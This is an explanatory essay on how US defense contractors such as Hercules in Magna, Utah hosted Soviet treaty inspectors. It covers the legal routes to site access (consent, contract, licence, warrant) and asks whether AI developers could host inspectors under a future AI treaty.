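# How private defense contractors came to host foreign arms control inspectors, and whether AI developers could

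## Why an inspection treaty depends on private companies

Arms control treaties commit states to limit or give up certain weapons. Since the late 1980s, many have also let each side send inspectors to check on the other. Only states sign these treaties, but in the United States private companies build the missiles and make most of the chemicals that the treaties cover, often on their own property. The government can therefore promise a rival access to a plant it does not own, and must then find a way to keep that promise.

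The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union depended on the cooperation of a private company, Hercules. Article XI named the company's rocket motor plant in Utah and required the United States to ensure that Soviet inspectors could set up permanent monitoring there within six months (*INF Treaty Text*, 1987, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit). Hercules was not a party to the treaty, so if its managers had refused to let the inspectors in, the United States would have been in breach.

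### What inspectors do at a site

In an on-site inspection, a treaty's inspectors visit a place in the inspected state to check that state's compliance. Each state first files a declaration of its sites and activities, and the inspectors' work is mostly comparing that declaration with what they count on site. Satellites can do part of this job, but they cannot see into a closed building or a missile canister. Inspectors may also watch the host destroy its weapons. Roland Lajoie, in *The INF Treaty*, described leading an American team to the Soviet test range at Kapustin Yar to witness the first destruction of a Soviet missile under that treaty.

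In portal monitoring, resident inspectors continuously watch what leaves a plant through its gates. The INF Treaty needed it because two Soviet missiles looked alike. The Soviet Union had agreed to give up the SS-20, but it still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty permitted, at a plant in Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometers from Moscow. The missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official history, says the most obvious differences were that the SS-25 had a third stage and that its second stage was 3.07 meters long, against 2.87 meters on the SS-20. So up to 30 Americans monitored the Votkinsk plant day and night. They weighed and measured any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile, scanned its contents, and eight times a year chose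 a canister and looked inside. They had no right to enter the plant. The Soviet post in Utah existed for reciprocity, since the United States was not assembling any missile that could be confused with a banned one.

A short-notice inspection is a visit announced only hours or days ahead, to a site on an agreed list. Under the INF Treaty, a Soviet team of up to ten people could land in Washington or San Francisco and only then name the site it wanted to inspect. The Americans had nine hours to get the team there, and the team had 24 hours to inspect the site. The list for these visits included depots, repair shops and plants that produced launchers, but not plants that produced missiles.

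A routine inspection is one that the treaty provides for as a matter of course, at a declared site, without anyone suspecting a violation. Typically, a team visits a declared chemical plant and compares the equipment and production records with what the company reported. Because "routine" refers to the reason for a visit rather than its timing, a routine inspection can also come at short notice, as the INF visits did.

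In a challenge inspection, one state alleges a specific breach by another and asks for a visit, possibly to an undeclared site. A government that suspects a rival of making nerve agent in a pesticide factory could demand that inspectors go there, though the factory's owner may never have considered the treaty. The Stockholm Document of 1986, an agreement among the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 European nations, had already introduced challenge inspections for large military exercises. No state could refuse one, but the quotas were tight, and the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, A New Agency* puts the total for 1987 at five. Military exercises are easier to open to inspectors than a privately owned factory, because the host government already commands the soldiers.

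### Whose inspectors, and whose plant

A company that hosts inspectors has good reason to care who employs them. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors were citizens of the rival state and worked for its government. The treaty's inspection protocol, in the Federation of American Scientists copy, forbade them to disclose what they learned without their own government's permission. This kept a Soviet inspector from making a manufacturer's trade secrets public on his own, but he could still report them to Moscow. Inspectors also held legal immunities in the host country, so a company that lost a secret to one of them would have had little hope of suing him.

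The alternative is an international organization with its own inspectors, who answer to the organization and owe it a duty of confidentiality. The inspected state is usually a member and has some say in the rules. Chemical and nuclear inspections work this way. A company may find these inspectors easier to accept, although they can still come from countries where its competitors are based.

Ownership of the site matters as much. The government owns some American weapons plants and has contractors operate them, as at the Army's ammunition plant in Lake City, Missouri. It can admit a foreign team to these plants and direct the operator to cooperate. At a plant the contractor owns, the company decides who may enter unless it has agreed otherwise or a law overrides it. Congress did not need this distinction when it described the INF sites in Justia's *Section 2595a*. It found that American officials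 escorted Soviet inspectors at places under the jurisdiction of the Defense Department or its contractors.

### The four treaties

The INF Treaty, signed in December 1987 and in force from June 1988, eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, about 2,700 in all. The ban had no end date, but most inspection rights lasted only 13 years. Portal monitoring under the treaty ended in Utah and Votkinsk in May 2001. The treaty lapsed on August 2, 2019, after the United States withdrew, citing Russian violations (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2019).

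START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, covered long-range weapons. The two countries signed it in July 1991, and it was in force from December 1994 to December 2009. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START*. It allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. It also provided for portal monitoring at a second private plant in Utah, the Thiokol Corporation's site at Promontory, where the company assembled the Peacekeeper missile. Russia's right to monitor the site ended with Peacekeeper production in April 2001, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet by the Pentagon's inspection agency, DTRA.

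New START followed in 2010 and took effect in February 2011. According to NTI's *New START fact sheet* (2021), it limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, or 800 missiles and bombers including those not deployed. The treaty had no portal monitoring, but each side could make 18 visits a year. The U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) divides these into ten visits to sites with deployed weapons and eight to sites with only non-deployed ones.

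New START expired on February 5, 2026, and nothing has replaced it. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia later refused to resume them. The United States declared Russia noncompliant for this, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, according to NTI. Russia later offered to respect the numerical limits for one more year, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the offer came without verification. The United States never formally answered the offer and said it wanted a new treaty instead, Liang reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). When the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented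 summit* (2026).

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is the only one of the four still in force. States began signing it in January 1993, it took effect in April 1997, and more than 190 states now belong. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Many ordinary industrial chemicals can also be used to make weapons, so CWC inspectors visit commercial factories that have never sold anything to an army.

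### The agencies

Each treaty needs people to receive the inspectors. President Reagan ordered the creation of the On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988, five weeks after he signed the INF Treaty. The agency, part of the Defense Department, sent American inspectors abroad and supplied escorts for Soviet inspectors at American sites. An escort is an official of the inspected state who accompanies inspectors and keeps them to what the treaty allows. The official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists gives early estimates of up to 400 staff and a budget of more than $120 million a year. The director of the FBI chose the agency's deputy director for counterintelligence, one of three deputies, which suggests that Washington feared the inspectors might spy. Later treaties brought more work, and Harahan wrote in *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* that the agency expanded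 to 760 people between 1991 and 1994.

In 1998 the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) absorbed the On-Site Inspection Agency. Chemical inspectors come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). DTRA escorts them at Defense Department sites in the United States, according to its *On-Site Inspection and Building Capacity Directorate*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, better known for export controls, hosts them at commercial plants.

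### Why the question now arises for AI developers

No treaty provides for inspections of AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to open a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) classes these arrangements as confidence-building measures and points out that they have no mechanism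 for verification or enforcement.

The two governments may never go further. China still refuses to join nuclear disarmament talks, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails on AI. But if they did agree to limit how companies train or release models, each would want proof that the other was complying, and much of that proof would be in offices and data centers that AI developers own or rent from other firms. The situation would resemble the one in Utah, except that Hercules and Thiokol made missiles for the government that asked them to admit inspectors. AI developers sell mainly to businesses and the public, so a government has less leverage over them as a customer.

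The answer may also be worth working out early, because inspections can begin soon after a treaty is signed. The United States proposed on-site inspections to the Soviet Union for more than 30 years with little result. But Soviet monitors arrived in Utah on July 2, 1988, less than seven months after the two countries signed the INF Treaty.

### What the host government has to settle

Before inspectors arrive, the host government needs a legal basis for letting them in: the owner's consent, a term in a contract, a condition in a license, or a statute backed by a court order. It also has to prepare the site. The INF protocol allowed one hour for briefings and safety procedures once a short-notice team reached the gate, far too little time to decide which rooms and machines are sensitive.

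Protecting secrets requires limits on what inspectors can see and record, as well as on what they can disclose. On short visits under the INF protocol, only the hosts could take photographs, at the inspectors' request, and each side received a copy. Inspectors could look into a container or a room only if it was large enough to hold an item that the treaty covered. This size rule suits missiles because they are big, but it helps less when the secret is the same size as the item being inspected, or is the item itself.

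The INF protocol split inspectors' living costs between the two governments. The inspecting state paid for its resident monitors, and the host state paid for teams on short visits. A company and its government have to settle between themselves who pays for the company's own expenses, such as staff time, new fences and lost production.

The government also needs the company's willing cooperation, which is harder to write into a contract. Under the INF protocol, the escort at each site had to include representatives of the facility. When inspectors saw something they could not explain, they asked the escort to clarify it, and any question left open went into the inspection report. If a plant's staff obeyed every rule but helped no more than they had to, Washington could end up with a written list of Soviet doubts to answer.

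## Choosing the legal basis for entry: consent, contract, licence or warrant

An American company can turn away a treaty's inspectors even though the Constitution makes treaties part of the "supreme Law of the Land". Treaties still rank below the Constitution itself. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court considered whether the armed forces could court-martial soldiers' civilian relatives overseas for capital crimes in peacetime. Justice Black concluded that the government must obey every limit in the Constitution when it acts against its citizens, even abroad, and that an international agreement does not release it from those limits. Only three other justices joined his opinion, but *Challenging Challenge Inspections* (Hersey and Ventura, 1998) notes that the Restatement, a standard summary of American law, treats the principle as settled.

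Many treaties also need an act of Congress before they affect private citizens. *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution* (Stockton 1992) explained that the CWC is one of them because it obliges each member to pass its own laws. Stockton wrote the study with Edward Tanzman and Barry Kellman for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty.

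The three also concluded that a foreign inspector's visit counts as a search by the American government, which matters because the Constitution does not restrain foreign governments. They reasoned that the inspectors would enter under an American statute and with American visas, and that American officials would have to compel any owner who resisted. Burrus Carnahan, another lawyer who studied the treaty, had argued in 1991 that the Fourth Amendment does not apply to an international body's inspectors, just as it does not apply to a private person who searches something. Stockton's view is more convincing, because inspectors whom federal officials bring to the door have little in common with private people acting on their own. The Justice Department later assumed in its planning that the amendment applied.

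The problem does not arise at a plant that the government both owns and operates, because the government has no constitutional rights to assert against itself.

### What the courts require

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and courts usually read it to require a warrant. In a criminal case, a judge grants one only if the police show a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime in a particular place. Routine arms inspections could not meet that standard, because inspectors visit plants that nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

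The Supreme Court dealt with a similar difficulty over housing inspections in 1967. In *Camara v. Municipal Court*, a San Francisco man had refused three times to let inspectors into his home without a warrant. The Court agreed that they needed one, but made it easier to get. The inspectors had to show only that they were following reasonable standards for choosing which buildings to inspect, not that this man had probably broken the housing code. In *See v. City of Seattle*, the Court applied the warrant rule to commercial property too, although it said that a business can expect less privacy than a household.

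This is the origin of the administrative warrant, a court order for a regulatory inspection that is justified by neutral selection criteria rather than evidence of a crime. *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) confirmed that the Labor Department needed such a warrant if a business refused to admit its inspectors. The Court reasoned that inspections could still be a surprise, because an inspector who was turned away could get a warrant without telling the owner and return unannounced. It also expected most businesses to consent without one.

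Some industries have even less protection. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), which concerned an automobile junkyard, the Court allowed inspections of "closely regulated" businesses without a warrant, on three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and it must need warrantless inspections to make the regulation work. The statute must also substitute for a warrant by telling owners that inspections will come and what they will cover, and by limiting the inspectors' discretion.

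A government with treaty obligations would find this exception attractive, because a judge who refused a warrant could put the country in breach. Stockton therefore recommended a statute that would regulate the makers of the most dangerous chemicals thoroughly enough for the exception to cover them. By then lower courts had read the category of closely regulated industries broadly, to include day care providers, funeral parlors, banks and commercial fishing. But they took the exception's conditions seriously. In 1990 a federal appeals court found that Wyoming's gas stations were closely regulated but still struck down warrantless inspections of them, because owners had no assurance that the inspections would be regular. Stockton worried that the draft CWC had the same flaw, since it did not specify how often inspectors would come.

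The Supreme Court's decision in *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015) made relying on this exception much riskier. Los Angeles required hotels to keep a register of guests and show it to any police officer on demand. An operator who refused could face arrest on the spot, six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court struck the rule down by five votes to four because operators had no chance to put their objections to a neutral decision-maker before risking a penalty.

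The city had also argued that hotels were closely regulated, and the majority's answer to that argument matters more for treaty inspections. Justice Sotomayor wrote that in 45 years the Court had put only four industries in that category: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. She reasoned that hotels pose no comparable danger to the public, and that rules that apply to many kinds of business do not make any one of them closely regulated. Little wrote in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required* that the Court appeared to be restricting its earlier doctrine.

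The ruling makes Stockton's proposal look doubtful. The city had not argued that its own inspection rule made hotels closely regulated, and the majority said it was wise not to. Stockton wanted to make a similar argument, using the treaty's implementing statute to create the regulation that would excuse inspectors from getting warrants. The argument might still succeed for a plant that makes ingredients for nerve agents, because such a plant is more dangerous than a hotel, but a government would be unwise to make a treaty depend on it.

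*Patel* does little to limit an inspection program that uses warrants. The majority confirmed that officials may still get an administrative warrant without the owner present. It added that they may guard records until a hearing if they reasonably suspect tampering.

### The 1996 plan for chemical inspections

By 1996 the CWC was before the Senate, and critics complained that it would send foreign inspectors into private property without warrants. Richard Shiffrin, a deputy assistant attorney general, answered them in the Justice Department's testimony, *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996). He was discussing a proposed law, and Congress enacted one with its own warrant procedure two years later.

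Shiffrin said officials would first ask for consent, which he expected to get in most cases because the chemical industry supported the treaty. If the owner of a declared plant refused, they would apply for an administrative warrant. He was confident they would get one, since the OPCW would choose plants by neutral criteria and owners would know from their own declarations that inspectors might come. If another state alleged a breach at an undeclared site and the owner refused entry, the government might need a criminal warrant. These procedures would apply except in an emergency.

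An application for an administrative warrant would need a sworn statement that the treaty was in force for the United States, that the site was subject to the kind of inspection the OPCW wanted, that officials had followed the procedures for starting it, and that the government would keep the inspection reasonable and within its legal limits. None of this requires any suspicion of the company. The warrant would list the areas, items and documents that inspectors could examine, when they had to start and finish, and the names of the OPCW and American representatives.

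As far as the treaty allowed, the bill also put some material off limits, including pricing, personnel, research and patent data. The final treaty had also removed one of Stockton's worries by limiting routine inspections to two a year at each declared plant, except those that make the small permitted quantities of the most dangerous chemicals.

A foreign government could still demand a visit to an undeclared site when no judge would grant a warrant. For that case, Shiffrin pointed to a clause in the treaty that lets a state take its constitutional obligations on searches and property into account when it grants access. He said the United States would still be in full compliance if the Fourth Amendment stopped an inspection.

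### What the critics got right

Roger Pilon of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told a Senate subcommittee that the treaty was beyond repair. He drew heavily on an analysis by John Yoo, a law professor who doubted that the inspections would satisfy *Burger*. Pilon agreed that they appeared to fail three of the five conditions Yoo found in that case.

This objection has force only if the inspectors come without a warrant. Shiffrin's plan provided for one whenever an owner refused, except in an emergency, and Yoo himself had suggested that Congress require a federal judicial officer to issue warrants. The plan therefore mostly answered the objection for declared plants. Pilon also attacked the exception for closely regulated industries itself. He read the Fourth Amendment as a right to be free from searches unless a disinterested party finds that particular facts justify them.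 An administrative warrant would meet only half of that standard, because a judge issues it but needs no facts that point to a violation. Pilon's reading of the text is serious, but it would also rule out most fire and housing inspections that owners resist, and the Supreme Court did not require that much in *Camara*.

Yoo also objected that foreign officials could not carry out searches under American law. He took the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which sets out how federal officers must be chosen, to mean that anyone who exercises federal power must ultimately answer to the American people. Shiffrin did not address this objection in his testimony. His plan partly met it, because American officials would apply for the warrant and attend the inspection, but OPCW employees would still do the inspecting.

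Pilon saw a problem even with Yoo's solution. If the United States insisted on warrants, he argued, other countries could claim similar protections and American inspectors would find out less abroad. Hersey and Ventura developed this worry for challenge inspections and made a stronger case. They argued that judges would usually have to refuse a criminal warrant. A state that asks for a challenge inspection must describe the suspected breach and supply the information behind its concern, but it does not have to prove the breach or reveal its sources, which may well be spies. A judge who knows nothing about the informant has little basis for finding probable cause, and the request might not identify which rooms to search or what evidence to look for.

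They did not expect an administrative warrant to help either. Most homes and businesses have nothing to do with the chemical industry, so their owners have no reason to expect inspectors. There is also no neutral plan for selecting such sites, because another government chooses the one to be inspected.

Shiffrin had already conceded much of this. He was satisfied that a refusal would be lawful under the treaty, but his critics, Hersey and Ventura, thought it would be politically disastrous. They asked how Washington would react if Iran blocked an inspection to protect a factory owner's rights. Washington would assume Iran was hiding something, and other states would assume the same of the United States if it did the same.

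Both sides seem right, because the treaty's clause protects the United States from a charge of breach but doesn't help the state that wanted to know what was in the building. Hersey and Ventura overstated the problem when they wrote that a request could rest on conjecture alone, since the treaty asks for supporting information. A government that badly wanted the inspection could also offer the judge more evidence, if it was willing to expose its sources. There would be some time for this, since the host state has 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before it must let them inside the site.

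An April 1997 version of the implementing bill barred courts from issuing any injunction that would stop an inspection. Stockton had recommended such a ban in 1992, along with a right to sue the government for damages afterwards. When Pilon found the idea in a later paper by Kellman and Tanzman, he wondered scornfully whether Tanzman would also let the government limit people's speech as long as it compensated them.

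Hersey and Ventura considered the ban unconstitutional because damages cannot undo an illegal search. Shiffrin's testimony did not mention it. After *Patel*, the critics' position looks strongest where a company would be penalized for refusing inspectors who had no warrant. If a judge had already approved the visit, the company would have had a neutral review, and a ban on further delay would probably be easier to defend.

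### When the government has to pay

Even a lawful inspection can cost the government money, because the Fifth Amendment requires it to compensate owners when it takes private property for public use. For inspections, this applies to both information and the land itself.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property. It defined a trade secret as any formula, device or body of information that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors without it. The owner loses that property once others learn the secret. So if an inspector watched a production process and a foreign rival later copied it, the company could ask the American government for the value it had lost. An American official might also leak the secret by releasing a confidential report by mistake.

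Stockton advised letting companies specify the data they wanted to protect and setting up an office to pay claims without a lawsuit. He also suggested using existing regulations to warn companies that the treaty might expose some of their secrets to the OPCW. A warning would weaken a later claim, because the company would have done business knowing the risk. This may be a good legal tactic, but it would hardly make managers more willing to admit inspectors.

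In 2021, the Supreme Court strengthened landowners' right to keep people off their property. California had required farms to admit union organizers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid*, the majority held that this was a physical taking, for which the government must always pay. A treaty that puts foreign inspectors at a company's gates all day for years looks, on its face, like a greater intrusion.

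The Court did make exceptions. According to *Safety, Health, and Union Access in Cedar Point Nursery* (Sachs, 2022), the government can require access without paying if it does so for a legitimate purpose, either in return for a benefit or to avert a risk to the public. The majority added that health and safety inspections will "generally" not be takings. In dissent, Justice Breyer feared that the new rule might still make many of them takings, from food inspections to checks on preschools, according to the Environmental, Natural Resources, & Energy Law Blog at Lewis & Clark Law School. A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, welcomed the decision but expected lawsuits over the scope of the exceptions.

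Treaty inspections do not fit these exceptions neatly. A visit to check for chemical weapons resembles a safety inspection, since poison gas endangers the public. Resident monitors who measure trucks to reassure a foreign government are harder to justify as a safety measure. The government has a stronger case if access is a condition of a contract or license, because it has given the company something in return. Where no exception applies, the Fifth Amendment still allows inspectors to enter, but the government must pay the company.

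### What a contract or license may demand

The obvious way to secure entry to a weapons manufacturer is to write inspection into its contract. A company that agrees to admit inspectors has consented, so officials need no warrant. In *Zap v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court held that a contractor who had agreed to let the government examine his accounts to win its business had given up any claim to keep them private. Lower courts later applied the same reasoning to a bank with federal contracts and to pharmacists whom states paid to supply welfare patients.

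However, under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may refuse a benefit for many reasons but may not use it to make someone surrender a constitutional right. The Supreme Court stated this rule in *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972). Taken literally, it would have defeated the clause in *Zap*, so courts have had to decide which bargains go too far. They have been inconsistent, and the law professor Richard Epstein compared the doctrine to Banquo's ghost because it appears in some cases and not in others.

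Stockton found the most useful test in two federal appeals cases from 1983, which allow the government to attach a condition to a benefit if the two are rationally related. In *Parks v. Watson*, a city would sell land to a developer only if he gave it his geothermal wells for free. The court ruled against the city because the wells had nothing to do with the sale. In *United States v. Geophysical Corp. of Alaska*, a company objected that its permit to explore for oil and gas offshore required it to hand over its data for eventual publication. The company lost because the permits were part of a plan to develop energy resources and the government needed the data for that plan.

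A contract for rocket motors has an obvious connection to a missile treaty. A firm that sells the Army paint and also owns a pesticide factory would have better grounds to object if its paint contract required it to admit chemical inspectors to the factory. An AI developer with only a small government contract could raise a similar objection. Stockton thought it went too far to assume that every federal contractor could be made to accept inspections. He recommended a standard clause for contractors that handled the listed chemicals or did national security work. Congress's 1998 law on chemical inspections instead barred the government from making contractors waive their constitutional rights.

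Licenses raise the same question on a larger scale. Unlike a contract, which binds one company that has negotiated its terms, a license can bind a whole industry whose members must accept it to stay in business. Stockton found no case that tested a federal licensing scheme designed to extract such a waiver from a broad class of companies. He rejected the idea for chemical plants as constitutionally questionable, more expensive for the government than regulation, and more burdensome for industry. These objections are much weaker where companies already need a license for other reasons, as nuclear plants do. *Cedar Point* has since strengthened the case for licenses too, at least on compensation, because the majority accepted access as a condition of a permit.

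### Comparing the four routes

The table sets out how the routes differ in practice.

| Route | Whom it binds | How long it lasts | If the company refuses | What it costs the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The owner or operator who agrees | One visit, or until the company changes its mind | Inspectors wait outside while officials look for another legal basis | Little money, but often concessions on what inspectors may see |
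| Contract | The contractor, and subcontractors if the clause covers them | Until the contract ends | The government can claim breach and stop buying, which may not open the gate in time | Whatever the company charges for accepting the clause |
| License | Every company that needs the license | As long as the company holds the license | The agency can suspend or revoke it, and the company may have to stop work | A licensing system and its staff, plus the risk of a constitutional challenge |
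| Warrant | Whoever controls the premises it names | The dates and times it states | Officials can enter on a court's authority | A new statute, then lawyers' time for each application |

Duration matters most for portal monitoring. The INF Treaty provided for 13 years of inspections. If a production contract had ended in the fifth year, the company's promise to admit inspectors would have ended too. A warrant suits resident monitors even less, because it must state when the inspection will end. The US government would need a longer agreement with the company, or a license that the company could not operate without.

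Short visits are easier to arrange, and for these a warrant is the best safeguard against a company that agrees to an inspection and later refuses entry. A warrant works only if Congress has passed the necessary law before the inspectors arrive and the treaty requires sites to be chosen by neutral criteria. A government can secure that requirement only while it is still negotiating the treaty.

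## Preparing a private plant for resident inspectors: Magna, Utah, 1988 to 2001

Soviet and later Russian monitors watched the gates of a Hercules plant in Magna, Utah, for almost 13 years. No American weapons plant had hosted foreign inspectors around the clock before, so the company and the government had no model to copy. They also had only a few months to prepare a factory that was already operating.

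### How Hercules became a treaty site

Hercules Plant No. 1 was one of several rocket motor plants in the Bacchus Works, a complex about 15 miles west of Salt Lake City. From 1982 until June 1987, the plant made motors for the Pershing II, one of the American missiles that the treaty banned. Production ended six months before Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty.

The Soviet Union got a post at Magna to match the American one at Votkinsk, since the treaty gave each side a counterpart to almost every right it gave the other. The treaty called for an "agreed" plant that had once produced INF missiles or their parts.

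Companies probably heard about this late. Two weeks before the signing, Soviet negotiators accepted an American offer to open a missile plant and a launcher plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included* (1987). A senior American official said the Soviets had thought the United States was bluffing and would drop its own demands rather than let them in. Secretary of State George Shultz would not name the plants until the government had notified the companies and the local members of Congress. The newspaper guessed that the missile plant was a Martin Marietta site in Florida and corrected itself the next day.

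It is less clear who picked Hercules, because the official history of the On-Site Inspection Agency contradicts itself. According to one passage, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, the United States designated the plant, but according to another, the Federation's *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the Soviet Union chose it. Each passage probably describes one half of the same negotiation, since the treaty required both sides to agree on the plant. Accounts of Votkinsk also conflict. According to the official history, Soviet negotiators designated it, but according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, the Americans selected it. None of these accounts mentions Hercules taking part in choosing its plant.

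The company also had no control over how long the monitors would stay, because that depended on what a Soviet factory was making. After the treaty's second year, both posts would close early if the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling a missile that resembled a banned one. If assembly resumed, the monitors could return.

### Building a border inside the plant

When the treaty was signed, Hercules knew little about what hosting would involve. The Los Angeles Times' *Utah Town's Residents Are Ready for the Russians* (1987) reported that week that the company's local spokesman, Ted Olsen, could not say where the Soviets would live or exactly how they would operate.

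Planning at the site began on February 17, 1988, when three Soviet officials arrived for two days of meetings. One of them, Vladimir Sadovnikov, was the general director of the Votkinsk production association, so he would soon be receiving American monitors. The three discussed site preparations and access to medical care with officials from the On-Site Inspection Agency and the State Department. American officials had made a similar trip to Votkinsk two weeks earlier. In April a Soviet delegation visited the Hercules plant, while the two governments worked out procedures, equipment and housing in a series of week-long technical talks.

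The agency then had to isolate the inspected area, Lajoie explained, because Pershing motors had come from one part of a large complex that still made other rocket motors. James Szatkowski, the Navy officer who commanded the agency's detachment in Magna, worked with Hercules to start building a double chain-link fence around the area. The fence was nine feet high and two miles long and enclosed 185 acres, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

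This fence did much to protect Hercules' secrets. It marked the perimeter the Soviets could patrol and kept the rest of the Bacchus Works out of the inspection. But Hercules still ran a rocket motor plant inside the fence, and an average of 400 to 500 trucks and other vehicles went in and out each week.

The United States also built a single portal road out of the plant. Any vehicle that could hold a banned missile, or the longest stage of one, had to leave by this road. Smaller vehicles could use two other exits, which the Soviets also watched. The treaty allowed the Soviets up to three buildings beside the portal road, within sight of the plant and the fence. During the technical talks, they said they wanted only one, a modular building that they would bring by air.

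Before the monitors arrived, the Americans gave the Soviets diagrams of the perimeter and roads, and photographs of the kinds of vehicles that would leave the plant. This was sensible, because disputes about whether a truck was large enough to inspect are easier to settle in advance than at the gate.

Szatkowski's small staff included technical managers, security people and contract specialists. They worked closely with the plant's managers and employees, who were all trained on the treaty and on security precautions. The training mattered for compliance as well as secrecy, because a dispatcher who sent a large crate through the wrong exit would have given the Soviets grounds for a complaint against the United States, even if the crate held nothing the treaty banned.

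A week before the Soviets were due, Lajoie, the agency's director, came to Utah for a final review. He praised Hercules for its cooperation after a difficult start and called the previous five months "hectic". He also told the local press that American escorts would always be with the inspectors, "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more."

### What the monitors could see

The monitors could watch every vehicle that left, but they could inspect only those large enough to carry the first stage of a Pershing II, which was 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters in diameter. The Americans had to declare these vehicles and send them along the portal road to the Soviet inspection area. There the monitors measured the cargo with a tape and a fixed rod, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

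An ordinary delivery van could therefore leave by a side exit without being opened. The monitors could see for themselves from their posts that the van was too small. A truck carrying a large rocket motor had to stop, even if the motor was for a missile that the treaty allowed.

This second case was the awkward one for Hercules. The Bacchus Works made motors for the MX, Trident and Midgetman missiles, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* (2019), a scanned copy of the official history. The history does not specify which of these motors came from inside the fence, but it includes a photograph of Soviet inspectors in anti-static suits examining a rocket motor product that had left the plant.

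The monitors at the gate could learn the outer dimensions of large cargo and how often it left, which over several years could have helped Moscow estimate the plant's output. They had no right to go inside, so they could not see how Hercules mixed its propellant, what tools it used or how many motors failed its tests.

Keeping them out also prevented one known method of spying. The Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door* recounts a Soviet defector's story that Soviet officials visiting aircraft plants had used adhesive on the soles of their shoes to pick up metal filings, which revealed the alloys in use.

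Hercules' secrets were safer partly because the Soviets did not use all their treaty rights. Both sides could install equipment to scan a missile inside its container, but the Soviets chose not to install any in Utah. They had less need for it because they were not trying to tell two similar missiles apart. Scanning would have been a much more intrusive way to inspect Hercules' large products than measuring them with a tape measure.

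The rule also changed after inspections began. In December 1989 the two governments signed an agreement on procedures that lowered the length threshold from 3.68 to 3.25 meters, which opened somewhat shorter cargo to inspection. A company that had planned its shipments around the original figure would have had to revise its plans. Any host faces this risk if its obligations come from a treaty that others can change.

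American counterintelligence officials also worried about what Soviet inspectors might do away from the plant gate. *8 Soviet Missile Pact Inspectors Barred as Spies* (Los Angeles Times, July 1988) reported that the United States had turned down eight proposed inspectors because it suspected them of being spies. Seven of the eight were meant for Magna, which the officials considered more vulnerable to spying than any other site. One official said the Soviets had agents and listening posts on both coasts but none in the middle of the country. Others feared that an engineer could buy parts at a local electronics store and build a listening device in his quarters, which American guards had no right to enter.

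Other companies nearby were exposed too. The Deseret News recalled in 2001 that the inspectors could travel up to 31 miles from their housing, and that Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah was concerned about the defense firms within that distance. Those firms had no treaty obligations, and a fence around Hercules did not protect them. The main safeguards were the right to reject inspectors without giving a reason, baggage searches on arrival, and escorts.

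### What obliged Hercules to cooperate

It is not clear what, if anything, legally bound Hercules to host the monitors. The official history's account of the preparations covers the fence, the road and the training, but mentions no contract change, separate agreement or payment to the company. Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), reviewed how the United States was carrying out the treaty. The public summary of its report, *Arms Control* (1991), mentions none of these either.

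Such a document may still exist. The contract specialists in Szatkowski's detachment would have been the obvious people to draft one. But the detachment also had contracts for the Soviet warehouse and for paving the inspection area, so the specialists' presence proves little about Hercules.

The company seems to have been unwilling at first. On June 1, 1988, the day the treaty took effect, *The Washington Post* ran an article headlined "Missile Maker Unhappy That Russians Are Coming", which the official history cites in its passage on Hercules. Lajoie's remark about a difficult start also suggests reluctance, although the history does not say what the difficulty was. Contractors may not have had a proper chance to react to proposals that affected their property, since GAO included giving them that opportunity in its list of lessons for later treaties.

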